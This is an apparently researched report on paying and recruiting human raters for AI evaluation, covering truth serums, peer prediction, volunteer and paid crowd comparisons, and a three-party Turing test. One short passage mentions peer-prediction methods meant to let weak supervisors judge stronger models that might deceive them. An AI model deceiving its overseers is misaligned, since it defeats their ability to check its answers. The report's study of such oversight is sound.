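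This reasoning leads to what game theorists call a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If everyone else answers honestly, no rater can expect to gain by lying. The result also needs several other assumptions:

- There are enough raters that one person barely changes the averages.
- Everyone starts with the same beliefs about how tastes might be distributed.
- People who share a taste draw the same conclusion from it about the population, and people with different tastes draw different conclusions.
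- Raters try to maximize their expected score.

Lehmann notes that existing datasets often show people starting with very different beliefs. A rater who likes unrhymed poems and knows that this is unusual might expect 30% of people to choose the unrhymed poem, B, and think that other raters will predict 35% on average. Choosing B honestly has an expected score of about log(0.30/0.35), or −0.15, while choosing A has an expected score of about log(0.70/0.65), or 0.07. The Truth Serum would therefore pay this rater more for lying, as an agreement bonus would.

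### Peer prediction

In peer prediction, the researcher makes the forecasts instead of the raters. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed using one rater's opinion to calculate how likely a second rater is to give each possible answer. The first rater's pay then depends on the probability this calculation gave to the second rater's actual answer.

Miller and colleagues imagine a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%, so a typical buyer has a 65% chance of liking it. A buyer who dislikes the product should conclude that it is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. A bonus for agreeing with the next buyer would therefore pay the disappointed buyer to say they liked it.

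Under peer prediction, an honest report of dislike leads the researcher to forecast a 54% chance that the next buyer is pleased and a 46% chance that they are not. A false report of satisfaction changes the forecast to 71% and 29%. If raters earn the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens, the disappointed buyer's expected scores are

honest report: 0.54 log(0.54) + 0.46 log(0.46) = −0.69

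false report: 0.54 log(0.71) + 0.46 log(0.29) = −0.75

Raters now score higher by answering honestly, because lying makes the forecast worse. The researcher can add a constant to the scores so that no rater owes money, and multiply them to increase the difference in pay between honest and dishonest answers. If the multiple is large enough, the extra pay also makes it worthwhile for raters to read carefully before answering.

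In the same example, the first part of the Truth Serum score also rewards honesty. With many buyers, the disappointed buyer can expect to score about 0.15 for telling the truth and −0.19 for lying. Unlike peer prediction, the Truth Serum does not require the researcher to know the figures of 85% and 45%. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings. That might work for restaurants, but a developer testing a new language model has only ratings of older models.

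A rater may also know more about other people's tastes than can be inferred from the rater's own opinion. Miller and colleagues discuss an economist on a grant panel who knows enough computer science to guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. The panel's forecast uses only the economist's stated opinion, so the economist can sometimes improve the forecast by misreporting it. Raters of generated text are often in this position, because someone who prefers a blunt answer may know that most people will like the polished one.

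### Earning the bonus without reading

Raters may have good reason to be honest if they expect everyone else to be, but they may also have good reason to give a meaningless answer if they expect everyone else to give it. Economists call the second outcome an uninformative equilibrium. In the product example, if every buyer claims to be pleased whatever they thought, each earns log(0.71), or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if everyone tells the truth. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that truth-telling is typically not the best-paid equilibrium.

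The Truth Serum has the same weakness in a milder form. If everyone chooses A and predicts that everyone will choose A, each rater scores zero. When α is 1, honest raters also score zero on average, because some raters gain what others lose. Raters could therefore skip reading the text without losing money.

Miller and colleagues recognized that raters might collude, and suggested choosing at random which raters to compare only after the ratings are in. This makes it hard for two friends to help each other, but it does not stop a whole crowd from always giving the favourable answer. Miller and colleagues also showed how to fund each rater's payment from the others, so that the raters cannot all profit by colluding, although this does not give them a reason to be honest.

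Gao and colleagues tested whether people would find these equilibria. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk for a game about Halloween. In each round, a group of players took the role of children visiting a house, which was equally likely to be type A or type B. Each player privately received either M&M's or gummy bears, and the chance of M&M's was 20% at a type A house and 70% at a type B house. Players then told a clown which sweet they had received, and the clown paid them based on how their claims compared. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after every round.

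Players earned a dollar for taking part plus their average reward per round. The instructions avoided words such as "lying" and made clear that players could claim either sweet. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting.

| Reward per round in Gao and colleagues | Average if all were honest | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching another player on M&M's, $1.20 for matching on gummy bears | $0.91 | By the end, everyone was claiming M&M's in about 46% of games |
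| $1.50 for any match | $0.98 | By the end, everyone was claiming gummy bears in 36% of games |
| Four players, with rules that make unanimous claims unstable | $0.90 | No game settled on honesty; over half the players used a strategy close to random choice |
| Four players, with only $0.15 each for unanimous claims | $0.50 | No game settled on honesty; 26% of players were always claiming M&M's by the end |
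| $0.90 whatever the claim, playing alone | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

The rule that paid $1.50 for any match was a plain agreement bonus. Honesty was a good strategy against honest opponents, since a player with M&M's had a 59% chance of matching another player, and one with gummy bears had a 66% chance. About a third of players began honestly, but by the end everyone told the truth in fewer than 4% of games. Players said afterwards that they had noticed gummy bears were more common and deliberately settled on reporting them.

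The comparison with flat pay is imperfect because Gao and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to the five versions. They ran the versions one after another, using early results to design later ones. The players on flat pay also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, which could have kept them honest under any payment rule. Naming the sweet truthfully took no effort, whereas a rater has to read the text to give an honest opinion. Gao and colleagues accordingly limit their warning to work in which honesty takes about as much effort as strategic answering.

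Most raters work separately and never see each other's choices, which would make it harder for them to agree on one answer to give every time. They might still all follow an obvious rule, such as choosing the longer text, without communicating.

Some later mechanisms compare raters across many questions so that raters gain nothing by giving the same answer every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed one that rewards two raters for agreeing on the same item and subtracts how often their answers match on different items. Suppose honest raters agree on 70% of the pairs of texts they both see, and their answers to unrelated pairs match 50% of the time by chance. They earn 20 points, the difference between the two rates. Raters who always choose the first text earn nothing, because both of their rates are 100%.

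But raters who always choose the longer text also agree on every shared pair. If the longer text comes first half the time, their answers to unrelated pairs match only 50% of the time, so they earn 50 points, more than twice as much as the honest raters. The subtraction therefore still gives a large reward to raters who look only at length, although it removes the reward for ignoring the texts altogether. Length is an especially tempting shortcut for raters of generated text because they can see it at a glance and know that others can too.

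### Whether people tell the truth

The Truth Serum has done better in experiments than peer prediction did in the Halloween game, but most of those experiments did not test its formula. Prelec suggested that researchers could assure people that honesty would maximize their pay instead of explaining the method. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method because it works only if people believe the assurance, whether or not the researcher calculates any scores.

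In experiments by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people said which names they recognized on a list that included invented ones. Those told that the Truth Serum rewarded honesty claimed to recognize fewer names and were better at spotting the invented ones. When people were also paid for each name they claimed to recognize, telling them that honesty was rewarded almost cancelled the temptation to exaggerate.

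Weaver and Prelec also asked how much of their earnings people would donate. People gave 44% when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. With the assurance, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Barrage and Lee (2010) found that the assurance had a weaker effect among students voting on whether to fund a public good. About 40% voted to donate when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity worked as well as the assurance.

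In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls and paid them more for heads and high numbers, which gave them a reason to lie. Lehmann reports that the assurance reduced cheating, while showing people their running scores added little. Raters on fixed pay seldom have a reason to lie and are more likely to be careless.

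Survey questions without a built-in temptation are therefore a closer comparison. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked about health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and found no difference between people on a flat fee and people paid by the Truth Serum. When one answer was already selected, people in the Truth Serum group were slightly less likely to keep it, which suggests they took a little more care. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, failed to replicate an earlier effect on people's reports about themselves.

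The best evidence for the scoring rule itself comes from a version of the name-recognition experiment in which Weaver and Prelec gave no assurance. People saw only their scores after each question and claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence, and practice or fatigue could also change answers during a survey.

Rewarding people for matching a better-informed group may be more promising. Karger and colleagues (2021) gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people on Prolific. Some could earn more by predicting the forecasts of a separate group with excellent records. These participants were more accurate than people with no such incentive, and about as accurate as people whose pay depended on what happened. A developer could similarly pay crowdworkers for matching a panel of doctors on medical answers. But this would not show which answers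 the public prefers, because the workers would learn to imitate the doctors.

Lehmann also describes two trials of a variant called the Peer Truth Serum, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers reporting on themselves. Data quality improved in both by a small but significant amount. The students' task is among the closest to rating generated text because it involved judging other people's work, but a grader usually has an answer or a standard to grade against.

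### Written reviews and model answers

Peer prediction needs answers that a researcher can turn into probabilities, which until recently meant ratings or multiple-choice responses. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) extends it to written reviews. A language model uses one person's review to estimate how likely another reviewer's text would be. A reviewer who identifies a real flaw in a paper makes it easier to predict that someone else will mention the flaw, and so earns a higher score. A second version gives no credit for what the language model could have predicted from a synopsis of the paper.

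The researchers tried both methods on reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Human reviews scored highest on average, followed by reviews by GPT-4 and then GPT-3.5. The version with a synopsis penalized the generated reviews more heavily. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) applies peer prediction to the related problem of crowdworkers who hand their tasks to a language model.

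These scores could help a developer decide which written explanations to trust, but scoring existing reviews cannot show how people would write if their pay depended on the scores. A reviewer who knew the rule might drop an objection that no one else was likely to raise, as the expert did with the Iberian lynx.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, with no human raters to pay. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. The method aims to let weak supervisors judge stronger models that might deceive them. Human raters face the same difficulty when a model's answer is too technical for them to check. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and a shared mistake can help predict another model's answer as well as a correct answer can.

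## Paid workers, volunteers and students compared on the same tasks

Participants on LabintheWild, a website for online experiments, are unpaid, but at the end of each experiment they learn something about themselves, such as how their taste compares with other people's. *Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (Ye, Reinecke and Robert, 2017) compared these volunteers with Mechanical Turk workers on a task that, like choosing the better of two poems, has no right answer.

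### Rating the same websites twice

Participants viewed 30 website screenshots for half a second each and rated their visual appeal from 1 to 9. They then rated the same 30 again in a new random order. Ye and colleagues measured self-consistency as the average change between the two ratings, so a lower number means more consistent ratings. Paid participants received $0.80, or about $6 an hour.

| Group | People | Reward | Average change |
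|---|---|---|---|
| LabintheWild volunteers | 29,999 | Feedback | 0.85 |
| Ordinary Mechanical Turk workers | 53 | $0.80 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary Mechanical Turk workers | 53 | $0.80 and feedback | 1.01 |
| Workers with Master status | 51 | $0.80 | 0.86 |

Ordinary paid workers changed their ratings by an average of a tenth of a point more per website than volunteers did, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A few careless workers could account for the whole gap. Two ratings picked at random from 1 to 9 differ by 2.96 points on average, so if two or three of the 53 workers clicked at random and the rest were as consistent as the average volunteer, the workers' average change would be about 0.95 points. The workers' changes also varied more than the volunteers' (a standard deviation of 1.17 against 0.95), as we would expect if a few workers were careless.

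Ye and colleagues found the gap statistically significant, but their test treats every change in rating as independent. Thirty changes from one person are not independent, because some people are more erratic than others, and the paid sample is only 53 people. If workers' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, for example, the gap would fall just short of significance. Ye and colleagues also resampled 50 people from each platform and reported an effect of 16.98, which cannot be a difference on a nine-point scale. It matches their test statistic, so it is little help in judging the size of the gap.

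The Master workers had approval rates above 98% and had completed at least 1,000 tasks. They earned the same 80 cents as ordinary workers and were about as consistent as the volunteers, so payment alone does not make people inconsistent. Consistency differed nearly as much between the two kinds of paid worker as between paid and unpaid people, although both comparisons used equally small samples.

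Ye and colleagues expected feedback to help, since feedback about people's taste is accurate only if they answer truthfully. Among ordinary workers it made no significant difference, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The offer of feedback may attract careful people without making anyone more careful, or it may motivate only those who already wanted it. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no paid volunteers and no volunteers without feedback.

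### Attention checks in five pools

Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to five groups. Participants from Mechanical Turk, Prolific and CloudResearch earned $0.96 each. CloudResearch recruits from Mechanical Turk but admits only workers on an approved list and blocks duplicate IP addresses and suspicious locations. Qualtrics, a survey company, rewarded its participants with cash, gift cards or air miles and did not let the researchers set the amount. Students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison earned course credit through SONA, a system for running subject pools.

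| Measure in Douglas and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | CloudResearch | Prolific | Qualtrics | Students (SONA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check: select "strongly agree" | 94% | 97% | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| Attention check: 3 × 4 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| Attention check: recall a colour named in the consent form | 76% | 96% | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Attention check: leave a box empty | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
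| Attention check: avoid claiming a type of colour blindness that does not exist | 89% | 98% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| Took more than three minutes | 83% | 89% | 90% | 79% | 82% |
| Left a sensible comment or none | 82% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Described own data as good | 54% | 80% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Unique participant ID | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Unique internet address | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% | – |
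| Unique location | 53% | 90% | 90% | 89% | – |
| **Usable respondents** | 26% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 53% |
| **Cost per usable respondent** | $4.36 | $2.00 | $1.90 | $8.17 | $0 |

Respondents counted as usable if they failed at most one of the five attention checks and met all the other conditions. The researchers did not apply the address and location tests to students, who shared a campus.

The usable share ranged from 26% to 68% among three groups that earned the same amount, so the rate of pay cannot explain the range. The comparison between Mechanical Turk and CloudResearch is especially useful because both drew on the same marketplace. Some of CloudResearch's filters remove people who would fail the address and location tests, which inflates its advantage. But its participants also did better on measures the filters don't cover. For example, 82% could say which of three short videos they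 had watched, compared with 52% on Mechanical Turk.

Students did worse than Mechanical Turk workers on two of the attention checks and better on two others. The share of usable student responses is low partly because many students opened the survey, gave up and started again later, which left duplicate IDs. Restarting a survey is not the same as answering it carelessly. About 8% of students also left the demographic questions blank, evidently because they had quit by then. A similar share failed the arithmetic check, so some of those failures may be missing answers rather than wrong ones.

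Even so, students working for course credit were less consistent than most of the paid participants. The survey asked twice whether the government should invest in green energy, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.69 for students, 0.54 on Mechanical Turk, and 0.87 or 0.88 in the other three groups.

After Douglas and colleagues adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics, the share of students who gave usable data no longer differed significantly from CloudResearch's, though Prolific's remained higher. This adjustment is not very reliable, since nearly all the students were about 18 and hardly any of the paid workers were. Because every student earned credit, we also can't tell whether the same students would have been more careful if they had been paid $0.96 instead.

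*Types of Motivation Affect Study Selection, Attention, and Dropouts in Online Experiments* (Jun, Hsieh and Reinecke, 2017) cites older research in which volunteers "seemed more interested and cooperative" than students, who often take part under some pressure. The volunteers also put more effort into the task. This may be a reason to worry about credit that students feel obliged to earn, but here too the volunteers had selected themselves.

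*Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* (Strange, Enos and colleagues, 2019) compared paid Mechanical Turk workers with volunteers from the Digital Lab for the Social Sciences, an online pool at Harvard, and found that the overall quality of their responses was comparable.

Attention checks may overstate how carefully paid workers read compared with students, because paid workers have taken far more surveys. In Douglas and colleagues' samples, the median CloudResearch participant reported taking 800 surveys in the past year, compared with 170 on Prolific, 130 on Mechanical Turk and three among students. People who have seen hundreds of attention checks probably learn to spot them, and may pass without reading the rest of the survey any more closely than students do.

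### Who quits and who carries on

Pay can also affect which people supply most of the answers. *Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) used Google advertisements to attract people to quizzes on subjects such as disease symptoms and film directors. Questions with known answers tested how much each person knew, while others collected new information. In September 2013, 11,825 people clicked on an advertisement and 4,091 of them answered at least one question.

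Volunteers who knew little about the subject tended to leave after a few questions, while knowledgeable ones stayed. The researchers also hired workers on Mechanical Turk for 5 cents a question and on oDesk, a freelancing site, for $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups of workers were offered a bonus for a high score. Most of them did barely better than chance but kept answering. The best of them got 68% right.

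A dataset improves when weak contributors quit, even if nobody tries harder. Watts described the opposite pattern among paid workers, where those who performed badly did more when they were paid better.

The comparison in *Quizz* mixes the effect of payment with the effect of targeting, because the advertising system learned which websites sent knowledgeable volunteers and showed the advertisements there more often, while the paid workers were not targeted in this way. To measure the effect of targeting, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich ran two campaigns with the same budget and advertisements. The targeted campaign produced 2,866 answers, compared with 279 from the untargeted one, and its answers were more informative on average. Volunteers typically answered within 10 seconds and paid workers took about a minute, which suggests that the volunteers already knew the answers. The paid workers may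 even have made more effort.

Volunteers who do poorly also need some way to find that out. Someone who gets four medical questions wrong soon learns of it, but someone with poor judgement about poems can compare fifty pairs without finding out. A project could give raters similar feedback by showing them the answers to golden questions, though only for properties that have right answers, such as factual accuracy.

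The form of the feedback also affects how much people do. When Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich assigned users to different versions of the quiz, showing the correct answer after each question increased the number of answers by about 15%. Telling people only whether they were right had no clear effect on how much they did, so they may have cared more about learning than about being marked. People who saw a running total of their correct answers did about 9% more, but the total amount of information fell slightly, apparently because less competent users stayed longer. Ranking users by their percentage of correct answers discouraged them.

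Paid workers, too, sometimes quit because they are doing badly. In *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave workers on Mechanical Turk a task from Planet Hunters, a volunteer project that looks for planets around distant stars. A star dims briefly when a planet passes in front of it, and participants mark these dips on a graph of the star's brightness. The researchers used graphs with simulated dips, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 workers to one of three payment schemes, which paid about $5 an hour.

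| Group in Mao and colleagues | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 66% | 52% |
| Paid per mark | 64% | 49% |
| Paid per graph | 66% | 45% |
| Paid per minute | 71% | 50% |

The volunteers were no more accurate overall than the workers paid by the minute. How the researchers paid people made about as much difference as whether they paid them at all. Workers paid per mark made 1.9 marks on each graph, compared with 1.35 among those paid by the minute. The extra marks could have come from ambiguous dips in the graphs, without many workers being consciously dishonest. Workers paid per graph hurried, spending 21 seconds on each, compared with 35 seconds among those paid by the minute. The researchers assigned the payment schemes at random, so these differences are evidence that incentives affected the work. The comparison with volunteers is weaker,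 because the volunteers used a different interface and included keen amateur astronomers.

In an exit survey, a substantial number of the paid workers said they had stopped because they doubted the quality of their work. Some feared that rejected work would lower their approval rate, and others did not want to give the researchers bad data. The paid workers in *Quizz* may have had less to fear, since their base pay did not depend on a good score. If so, weak workers carry on when they expect to be paid regardless of quality, as many raters on fixed pay have good reason to expect.

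Volunteers in Mao and colleagues' study did better relative to paid workers as the task got harder. On the easiest graphs, a smaller share of the volunteers' marks was correct than of those made by workers paid per graph or per minute. On the hardest graphs, the volunteers' share was larger than that of workers paid per graph or per mark.

A similar pattern appeared when the reward was entertainment. In *To Play or Not to Play*, Krause and Kizilcec (2015) turned two tasks into online games and also offered them as paid work on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower, at rates meant to average $7 an hour. The simple task was to label a picture, and the harder one was to read a summary of a news story and write a question that the summary answered. Judges who did not know where the responses came from scored them from 0 to 1. Players and paid workers did about equally well on the pictures, but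 on the news summaries players averaged 0.92 and paid workers 0.78.

The paid workers had some advantages. They had no time limit, while players had 30 seconds. They were paid only if an automatic check rated their work highly enough, but they could revise work that fell short. Players, however, could choose the order of topics and skip a summary they did not like. Krause and Kizilcec also analysed only people who had given at least ten responses. Players of the news game averaged just over ten, so many probably quit too early to be included. People who found this harder game tedious could play something else. Krause and Kizilcec suggest that players are more selective, and point out that the picture game attracted 837 players while the news game attracted 238.

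### Knowing the subject

The largest difference between paid and unpaid contributors appeared on Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025) hired 115 people on Prolific to add missing professors and compared their edits by hand with those ordinary visitors made during the same six weeks.

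| Information in Wallace and colleagues | Unpaid visitors correct | Paid workers correct |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 96% | 76% |
| University | 98% | 98% |
| Year the professor joined | 94% | 50% |
| Research area | 96% | 63% |
| Bachelor's degree | 87% | 78% |

Unpaid visitors were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on the year a professor joined a university, which usually takes some searching to find. The unpaid visitors had an error rate of 6%, compared with 50% for paid workers. The two groups were equally accurate on the name of the university, which is easy to find.

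Some of the paid workers' mistakes look like lack of effort, such as copying the wrong year from a professor's page or leaving the bachelor's degree blank. Others look like lack of knowledge, such as confusing artificial intelligence with machine learning. In a survey, unpaid visitors rated their knowledge of computer science at 3.8 out of 5 on average, while the paid groups averaged between 2.4 and 2.9.

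The two groups also did different tasks. Visitors chose what to edit and could fill in a single fact they happened to know, while paid workers had to find a professor missing from the list and supply six pieces of information. Leaving a cell blank, such as the year someone joined a university, counted as an error only for paid workers. The figure of 1.9 therefore reflects differences in knowledge, effort and freedom of choice, and is weak evidence of how payment affects a given person.

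Higher pay did not close the gap. Accuracy was 79% at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16, and the differences were not statistically significant. Workers chose which offer to accept, so the groups may have differed. Among those who took the survey, workers paid $8 reported more knowledge of computer science than those paid $12 or $16.

Among people who judge model answers, the closest equivalent to a Drafty visitor is a programmer who enjoys comparing two pieces of code and skips the questions about tax law. That programmer's ratings may be excellent, but a developer who needs judgements on 500 particular prompts cannot let raters choose their questions, and will have to pay someone to judge the dull ones.

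### What volunteers cost

Students and volunteers can be slow to recruit. Douglas and colleagues needed a 14-week semester to gather their students, while the paid platforms took days. A typical study in the Harvard volunteer pool reached 403 people in 30 days. Building that pool to more than 16,000 members took just over three years, though only a few hours of student labour a week. Using volunteers can save a good deal of money, however. Strange and colleagues estimate that paying 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers the US minimum wage for a ten-minute study would cost over $1,200 before Amazon's fees.

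Recruitment is much faster when volunteers get something they want. LabintheWild attracts about 1,000 participants a day, largely through social media, news articles and word of mouth. A project that asks people to score summaries for coherence may struggle to offer anything as appealing as LabintheWild's test of their taste in websites. Drafty has had over half a million visitors, but most users do not contribute. During Wallace and colleagues' study, 2,723 unpaid visitors averaged at most one edit for every four people.

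Free labour can still require spending on other things. Advertising for *Quizz* cost an average of 16 cents for each answer the researchers could trust with 99% confidence. The cost was 54 cents for matching artists to songs, a task for which the system failed to find a group of people who knew enough. Games also need designers and programmers to build them before anyone can play.

Jun and colleagues asked 7,674 volunteers on LabintheWild why they had come and identified five motives: boredom, fun, comparing themselves with others, learning about themselves and helping science. People strongly motivated by boredom paid less attention and dropped out more often than people who wanted to help science. To check attention, the researchers added a sentence to the consent form asking participants to click on its last word.

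Some experiments attracted more people who wanted to compare themselves with others, and some attracted more who wanted to learn about themselves. Motives were also related to the results, so removing inattentive participants can change the findings if those participants tend to have particular motives. For example, if bored readers prefer short answers and skip the instructions, a developer who discards everyone who missed the attention check will overestimate how much people like longer answers.

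Volunteers also differ from the general public, though not always more than paid workers do. Jun and colleagues' participants had an average age of 24. The Harvard volunteers averaged 43, which was closer to the national average than the Mechanical Turk workers' 38. But 44% of the Harvard volunteers had no religion, compared with 40% of the Mechanical Turk workers and 21% of people in a national face-to-face survey. The Harvard and Mechanical Turk pools differed most in why people took part. About 86% of the volunteers said they would probably continue without any chance of payment, compared with 15% of the paid workers.

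Strange and colleagues repeated six well-known experiments with volunteers, and all six gave results similar to the originals. One of the originals had found that people support spending on "assistance to the poor" much more than on "welfare". An unusual sample can reproduce an effect like this because the researchers compare two versions of a question within the same sample. An unusual sample is more of a problem for preference labels, where the developer wants to know what people like on average and has no second version to compare.

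Researchers can influence which volunteers they get. *Research as Leisure* reports a field experiment on a large volunteer science platform, in which some people received messages emphasizing what the project would achieve or how much labour it needed. Both messages reduced the number who took part but improved the quality of the contributions, probably because the people who stayed were better suited to the task. A recruitment notice that says frankly how much work it takes to rate fifty summaries would probably have the same effect, which is useful if the project would still have enough raters.

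## Turing tests with volunteers, students and paid workers

Turing tests have correct answers, so they can show which of two groups of raters judges more accurately. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave the same test to students who received course credit and to crowdworkers from Prolific. They had posted the main results as a preprint in 2025, after running simpler tests with unpaid volunteers and with paid workers.

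### Students and Prolific workers

Each game had an interrogator and two witnesses, one human and one machine. The interrogator chatted with both at once on a split screen and then said which was human. Games lasted up to five minutes, but the interrogator could finish early. Participants played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness, and got no feedback between games.

The 126 students came from the psychology subject pool at the University of California, San Diego, and received course credit. The 158 Prolific workers were paid, but the methods section does not give the amount or mention a bonus for either group. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests offer incentives to see whether people judge better when more is at stake, so presumably nobody in this test earned more for a correct verdict.

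The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some games the researchers gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa a persona, telling them to write like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. In the others, the models got little more than some background facts and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human.

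Jones and Bergen say that a machine passes unless interrogators choose it as the human significantly less than half the time. The table covers 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students took it for the human | Prolific workers took it for the human | Passed with students | Passed with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | Yes | Yes |
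| LLaMa without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | No | Yes |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | No | No |

Students correctly identified the person in 61% of their games and Prolific workers in 47% of theirs, although the two groups met nearly the same mix of machines. Only the two gaps for LLaMa are individually too large to attribute to chance. But students did better in all six comparisons, and the overall gap of nearly 14 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

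A researcher who tested only Prolific workers would have concluded that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa could both pass with hardly any coaching, while one who tested only students would have concluded that neither could. When LLaMa was given the persona, workers chose it significantly more often than they chose the real person, but students did not.

These passes are less impressive than they sound, because a machine can pass if it plays too few games for the researchers to detect that it falls short. GPT-4.5 without the persona played only 76 games with Prolific workers, so its 42.1% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 53%.

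Both groups of judges ranked the machines in the same order, except for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without the persona, which were close together. A developer who only wanted to know which machine was more convincing would have learned much the same from either group.

### Did the paid workers pay less attention?

The Prolific workers might have taken part for the money and not tried very hard. If careless workers chose at random and the rest judged as the students did, the workers' figures should be closer to 50% than the students'.

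The results for the weakest machines fit this explanation well. If 30% of workers had guessed at random, workers as a whole would have chosen ELIZA in 27.8% of games and GPT-4o in 26.7%, which is very close to what happened. But guessing should also have lowered the share for GPT-4.5 with the persona from 69.2% to about 63%, whereas workers chose it more often than students did. That rise is small enough to be due to chance. The rise for LLaMa with the persona, from 45.4% with students to 64.7% with workers, is harder to explain, because random guessing can't move a share from one side of 50% to the other.

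The workers' verdicts look more like a general shift in favour of the machines. Students chose LLaMa with the persona 49 times and the person 59 times, or odds of 0.83. Multiplying those odds by 1.85, roughly the best single multiplier for all the machines, gives 1.54, or a share of 60.6%. The same multiplier also comes fairly close to the workers' verdicts on the other machines.

| Machine | Workers' share if 30% guessed | Workers' share if the students' odds rose by 1.85 times | Workers' actual share |
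|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 63.4% | 80.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaMa with persona | 46.8% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| LLaMa without persona | 33.5% | 39.9% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 34.4% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| ELIZA | 27.8% | 29.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 26.7% | 27.0% | 25.4% |

This pattern could arise if the human witnesses on Prolific were less convincing than the students, or if Prolific interrogators had different ideas about how a person writes. Some workers may also have been guessing. GPT-4o won 25.4% of its games with workers, so at most about half of the workers could have been guessing, and only if the rest never chose it. The true share was probably much lower, because some people had reasons for picking the wrong witness. Several chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

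Careless people may also follow a shortcut instead of guessing. Workers who skimmed the chat and picked the more casual writer as the human would have favoured models whose persona used slang. This explains less well why the same models without the persona also did much better with workers than with students.

Other evidence gives little reason to think Prolific workers are less attentive than students. In Douglas and colleagues' survey, Prolific participants did at least as well as students on all five attention checks. The students in the Turing test also had no obvious reason to try harder than the workers, since their credit apparently didn't depend on their verdicts either.

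Workers may have done better when they could not hurry. For the journal version, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people from Prolific and made every game last the full 15 minutes. These workers mistook ELIZA for the human in 16.8% of games and LLaMa with the persona in 55.6%, compared with 27.4% and 64.7% in the five-minute test. Their rate for ELIZA was slightly below the students'.

Neither drop is statistically significant by itself, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer test. The new participants also played four rounds instead of eight, so they may have been less tired. In the five-minute games, interrogators who talked longer were better at detecting LLaMa but worse at detecting ELIZA.

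### Other differences between the groups

Jones and Bergen suggest that students did better because they had more in common with the human witnesses. A student could ask about lunch spots on campus or the latest slang, and another student would probably know the answer. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news release about the research, gives the same explanation. The models had a list of current psychology courses, which would have helped with some of these questions but not most.

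Students were more accurate than workers with all but one of the questioning strategies that Jones and Bergen identified, and the differences were largest for logic and maths and for current events. This suggests that campus knowledge does not fully explain the students' advantage, because it should have helped most with questions about campus life. However, one game could include several kinds of question, so a student who asked for a sum may have learned more from a later question about the dining hall.

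A student witness may also have a better idea of what will convince a student interrogator. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 111 undergraduates play a simpler Turing test for course credit, with one witness per game. Then 50 people from the same student population read transcripts and gave their own verdicts. They agreed with the original interrogators 68% of the time, compared with 55% in an earlier experiment where the readers and interrogators came from different populations. The transcripts were different too, but the result suggests that people from the same population look for similar signs of humanity.

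A machine's share of wins in the three-party test depends on the human witness it competes against. If Prolific workers gave dull or evasive answers as witnesses, the machines would win more games even if the interrogators were just as good, which would produce the kind of general shift seen in the results.

Payment could therefore have affected the results through the witnesses as well as the interrogators. Workers who wanted to finish quickly might have put little effort into sounding human. But short, careless answers can also seem human, so it's hard to know whether this would lead to more or fewer "human" verdicts. The researchers could learn more by having students question Prolific witnesses and Prolific workers question students.

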